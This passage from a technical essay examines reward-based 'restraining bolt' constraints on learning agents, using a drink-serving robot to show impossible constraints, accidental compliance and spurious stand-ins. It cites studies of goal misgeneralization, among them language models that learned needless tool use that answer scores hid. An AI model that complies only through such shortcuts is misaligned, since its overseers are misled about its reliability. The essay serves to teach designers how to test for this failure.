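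Now take two guests, an adult and a minor, in two seats. The minor sits in seat 1 with probability 0.7. The adult must get beer and the minor must get juice. The robot senses the seats but not the ages, and it can't take a drink back.

| Seat 1 gets | Seat 2 gets | Minor in seat 1 (0.7) | Minor in seat 2 (0.3) | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| juice | beer | satisfied | broken | 0.7 |
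| beer | juice | broken | satisfied | 0.3 |
| juice | juice | broken | broken | 0 |
| beer | beer | broken | broken | 0 |

The robot can succeed with probability at most 0.7. Choosing at random doesn't help, since a robot that puts the juice at seat 1 with probability $r$, and otherwise at seat 2, succeeds with probability $0.3 + 0.4r$, which is largest when $r = 1$.

Either of two changes to the problem raises the limit to 1. If the rule lets the adult have juice, the robot can satisfy it in either seating by serving juice to both guests. Alternatively, the rule might cover only what each guest has at the end of the evening, with $q$ showing whether the drinks are currently right. The robot can then serve both guests, look at $q$, and swap the drinks if they are the wrong way round. It needs the signal to know when to swap, and it needs the second chance because otherwise it would learn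 of its mistake too late.

The robot can sometimes succeed even when one mistake is irreversible. Suppose giving beer to the minor breaks the rule permanently, but the robot may take juice back from the adult. It should first put juice at seat 1. If $q$ shows that the minor has juice, it takes beer to seat 2. Otherwise, it moves the juice to seat 2 and takes beer to seat 1. This always works, whereas a robot that started with the beer would break the rule on at least three evenings in ten.

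As with the two phrasings of the beer-and-coke rule, this plan works only if the automaton has to store the missing fact. It has to store it if the fluents indicate each delivery and removal as it happens, but not if they indicate what every guest currently has.

A signal that comes too late for one evening can still help on the next. If the same guests take the same seats every evening, a robot that remembers the first evening's result can be right from then on. Its expected number of failures is then 0.3 in total, however many evenings follow. If the guests choose their seats afresh each evening, its expected number of failures is 30 in 100 evenings.

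### When the agent has a partial clue

Situations that differ in a hidden feature rarely look exactly alike. A guest's voice or clothes may give the robot a clue to their age, and the success rate then depends on how strong the clues are. Zamir and Moses (2020) proved in *Probably Approximately Knowing* that the average strength of an agent's belief in a fact when it performs an action equals the probability that the fact holds when it performs that action. The theorem requires that, given the agent's information, the fact is independent of whether the agent acts. This condition always holds if the information determines the action.

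In their example, Alice and Bob must fire at the same time, but each message between them has a 10% chance of getting lost. Alice sends Bob two messages and then always fires. Bob fires if he receives at least one, so both fire with probability $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$. Before the firing time, Bob sends Alice "yes" or "no" to tell her whether he will fire.

| What Alice receives | Probability | Her belief that Bob is firing |
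|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "no" | 0.009 | 0 |

Alice's average belief is $0.891 + 0.1 \times 0.99 = 0.99$, the same as the success rate. She sometimes fires even when she is certain that Bob won't, but the pair still meet a target of 95%.

An agent that meets a high target can therefore act against its evidence only occasionally. Zamir and Moses also proved that if an agent is right with probability $1 - \varepsilon^2$, then its belief is at least $1 - \varepsilon$ for at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the times it acts. If 99% of the beers must go to adults, the robot's evidence has to justify at least 90% confidence for at least 90% of the beers it serves. Before training starts, a designer can check whether the robot's sensors are good enough for this.

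### What training does with an impossible constraint

Training by reward does not reveal whether a constraint is impossible to satisfy. If a bolt's constraint is impossible, like the one about flying pigs in De Giacomo and colleagues' remark, the learning algorithm still returns a policy. That policy makes the best trade-off the algorithm could find between the original reward and whatever part of the bolt's reward is attainable.

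For the two guests, suppose each delivery earns 1 and the bolt adds $B$ if the constraint holds. A robot that guesses the more likely seating earns $2 + 0.7B$ on average. Now suppose a host at the door knows who the minor is, and the time spent going to ask reduces the robot's reward by 1. A robot that asks is certain to satisfy the constraint and earns $1 + B$. This is better than guessing only if $B$ is above about 3.3.

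With $B = 2$, guessing earns 3.4 and asking earns 3, so the robot learns to guess and its success rate levels off at 0.7. A robot without a host would level off at the same rate, even though the constraint is satisfiable only with a host. If the designer raises $B$ to 5, guessing earns 5.5 and asking earns 6. The robot with a host can then learn to ask, while the one without a host stays at 0.7.

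Checking the automaton doesn't expose the impossibility either. Ending an episode once the automaton can no longer accept, as De Giacomo and colleagues did, catches only formulas that have become logically impossible to satisfy. If the constraint is to serve both guests and then have the rain stop, the automaton always has a path to acceptance, but the robot can't take the last step. The bolt's early rewards would even train the robot to make progress towards that step. No amount of extra training would let the robot satisfy the constraint.

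In a simulator, the designer can check more directly by training a separate network to predict the hidden situation from everything the agent has received up to the irreversible choice. If the best predictor is right 70% of the time and the agent succeeds 70% of the time, the agent probably can't do better without more information. This is only an estimate, because a weak predictor would make the limit look lower than it is.

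### Three ways to comply by accident

An agent can also score well on a constraint merely because the original task already favours compliant behaviour. If the juice stands nearer than the beer, a drink-serving robot without a bolt serves everyone juice and so never gives alcohol to a minor. If someone moves the beer closer, the robot starts serving beer to everyone, including minors.

Sometimes nothing the agent does in training can violate the constraint. If no minor attends any of the training parties, a robot that serves only beer never violates "no alcohol to minors".

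A feature that the agent can see may also stand in for the fluent. If the minor always sits in seat 1 during training, a robot that takes juice to seat 1 and beer to seat 2 scores 1. If the guests then swap seats, it scores 0. The same policy scored 0.7 when the minor sat in seat 1 on seven evenings out of ten, because its score is the proportion of evenings with the minor in seat 1. Its training score therefore does not predict its score under a different seating pattern.

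An age sensor might not prevent this. As long as the seats are fixed, the rules "juice for the minor" and "juice for seat 1" earn the same reward every evening, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the correct rule.

### Experiments in which a stand-in failed

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall from 1 to 0 in the success rate of a real two-armed robot. Written instructions told the robot to put a cup on the left or the right target. In every training demonstration, the left target went with a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, and the right target with a green cup and no towel. One model succeeded in 100% of trials with these pairings. When the researchers swapped them, so that the purple cup and the towel came with an instruction to go right, it succeeded in 0% and followed the colours every time. Another model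 trained on the same demonstrations fell from 100% to 47.5%. The researchers trained each model only once, and the robots learned by imitation instead of reward.

These robots used a stand-in even though the instruction gave them the correct information in every trial. A robot that can't sense age, by contrast, has to use a stand-in.

Gerigk and colleagues largely fixed the problem by adding a network that learned to predict the task from the robot's visual features, and training the visual part of the model to make that prediction harder. The model that had scored 0% on the crossed trials then scored 100%. The method was less reliable in simulation, where one large model still followed the visual cue about 90% of the time in one of three training runs. It also works only if the agent has something better than the cue to rely on, so it couldn't help the robot with two guests and no clue to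 their ages.

A stand-in can cause failures even if it isn't perfectly reliable in training. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The training data had equal numbers of both motions, but the horizontal one was more common against a white background. When tested against white, the robot succeeded 44% of the time, because it often pulled horizontally and the upper book fell. Rebalancing the training data raised the success rate to 84%.

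Camera position can have the same effect. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. They recommend collecting overlapping sets of recordings, for example by filming the same objects from several viewpoints. For the party robot, this would mean training with minors in both seats.

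Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many training examples must distinguish a goal from its stand-in for a reward-trained agent to learn the goal. In one task, a simulated mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was somewhere else in about 10% of the training mazes. The figure was also about 10% in a task with keys and chests, but about 1% in a maze where the stand-in was a dish that usually held the cheese. The reward was correct in all of these tasks, as it was in a well-known video-game experiment described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in which an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learned to go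 to the end of the level, where the coin usually was.

Rare exceptions have little effect on training because an agent loses little reward by ignoring them. If the minor sits in seat 2 on one training evening in a hundred, a robot that ignores this loses at most 1% of the bolt's reward, and training often stops before it recovers that last 1%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training more often on the mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result. In the corner task, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese outside the corner.

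If the rule allows both guests to have juice, this method should find that policy, which always satisfies the rule. If the adult must have beer, the robot can guard against the worst seating only by choosing at random which seat gets the juice, and this succeeds half the time in either seating. Choosing at random is more robust than always serving juice to seat 1, but if the minor sits there with probability 0.7, it lowers the success rate from 0.7 to 0.5.

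### Stand-ins that the agent creates

A stand-in for an unobserved feature can come from the agent's own habits rather than the designer's data. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) showed this in a maze where a signal at the start tells the agent which of two goals to visit. The agent learned to take the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other. Its location then revealed which signal it had seen, so it no longer needed to remember. When the researchers added ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other, it could no longer choose the correct goal.

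An agent with a restraining bolt may learn to ignore $q$ in the same way. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a corridor task in which the agent has to fetch a key at one end and then open a door at the other. The agent senses its position and whether it has the key, which is what a constraint automaton for "key, then door" would record. In training, it always starts near the key, so it usually has the key when it reaches the door. This happens 83% of the time if it moves at random and 99.9% of the time once it takes the best action nine times in ten, so the agent experiences arriving without the key less often as it improves.

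Agents trained directly on the estimated value of each action did poorly when they started next to the door without the key, but agents trained on the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the average in that situation, did well. Using the advantage gives more weight to rare cases. The effect disappeared when Suau rescaled the advantages within each batch of training data, as most implementations of one popular algorithm do. The tasks were small and designed to expose the problem, so it's unclear how much using the advantage would help elsewhere.

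Earlier training can also influence which stand-in an agent adopts. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects with a particular colour and shape, then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Many agents trained on two goals in succession still pursued features of the first after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the new one. The same problem may arise when a designer fits a bolt to an agent that already has a task, because its old habits could leave it with less reason to learn what $q$ means.

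### Testing whether compliance is reliable

The most direct test changes the fluent while holding the agent's features fixed. In a simulator, the designer swaps the guests' ages, leaves everything the robot senses unchanged, and lets the bolt update $q$ as usual. A robot that always takes juice to seat 1 passes with one seating and fails with the other. If the rule permits serving juice to both guests, a robot that does so passes with either seating. A robot also passes with either seating if $q$ contains the minor's seat and the robot uses it correctly.

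The designer can also test whether the robot uses $q$ at all by changing only $q$ and comparing the robot's action probabilities before and after. Suau did this with the key and found that the agents trained on action values largely ignored it in parts of the corridor.

The designer should also count how often the constraint applies. If one party in 1,000 includes a minor, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 test parties include none. The designer should therefore calculate the failure rate only over parties with a minor. To be 95% confident that this rate is below 1%, the designer needs about 300 such parties with no violations. At one in 1,000, that would take about 300,000 parties, so it's much easier to add minors to the simulation deliberately.

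Finally, the designer can train a second agent without the constraint. If the second agent complies as often as the first, the bolt may have contributed nothing. The designer can then make compliance harder, for instance by moving the juice further away, and see whether the agent with the bolt still complies.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used both a changed feature and a comparison agent. They used reinforcement learning to train language models that could search the web or run code. In training, every factual question carried an irrelevant tag, and no mathematics question did. They then gave the trained models school mathematics problems with and without the tag. In the most extreme case, the tag raised the rate of needless searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. For a model trained without tags, the rate rose only from 0.1% to 1.5%, so the habit came from the training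 data rather than the tag's wording.

The tagged model answered correctly 83.0% of the time with the tag and 84.4% without it. Scoring only the answers would have shown almost no difference, because the model could search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. The researchers removed the habit by having another language model judge whether each search was necessary and penalising unnecessary ones. Similarly, a bolt designer should look at the individual deliveries as well as the final score.

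Each of the main tests misses at least one kind of accident:

| Why the robot complied | Does swapping the ages reveal it? | Does counting the minors reveal it? | Does an agent trained without the constraint reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the juice was nearer | no | no | yes |
| no minors came | yes, if the swap makes a guest a minor | yes | yes |
| minors always sat in seat 1 | yes | no | no |

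In the last row, the agent trained without the constraint complies less often than the agent with the bolt. The bolt therefore appears to work, and in a sense it does, because the robot learned to use the seats from the bolt's reward.

A robot that passes a test with swapped seats may still be using another stand-in for age. Suppose minors always sat in seat 1 and arrived first in training, and the robot learned to give juice to whoever arrived first. It would pass if the designer swapped the seats but kept the order of arrival. To catch this, the designer has to vary every visible feature that correlated with age in training, separately and in combination.
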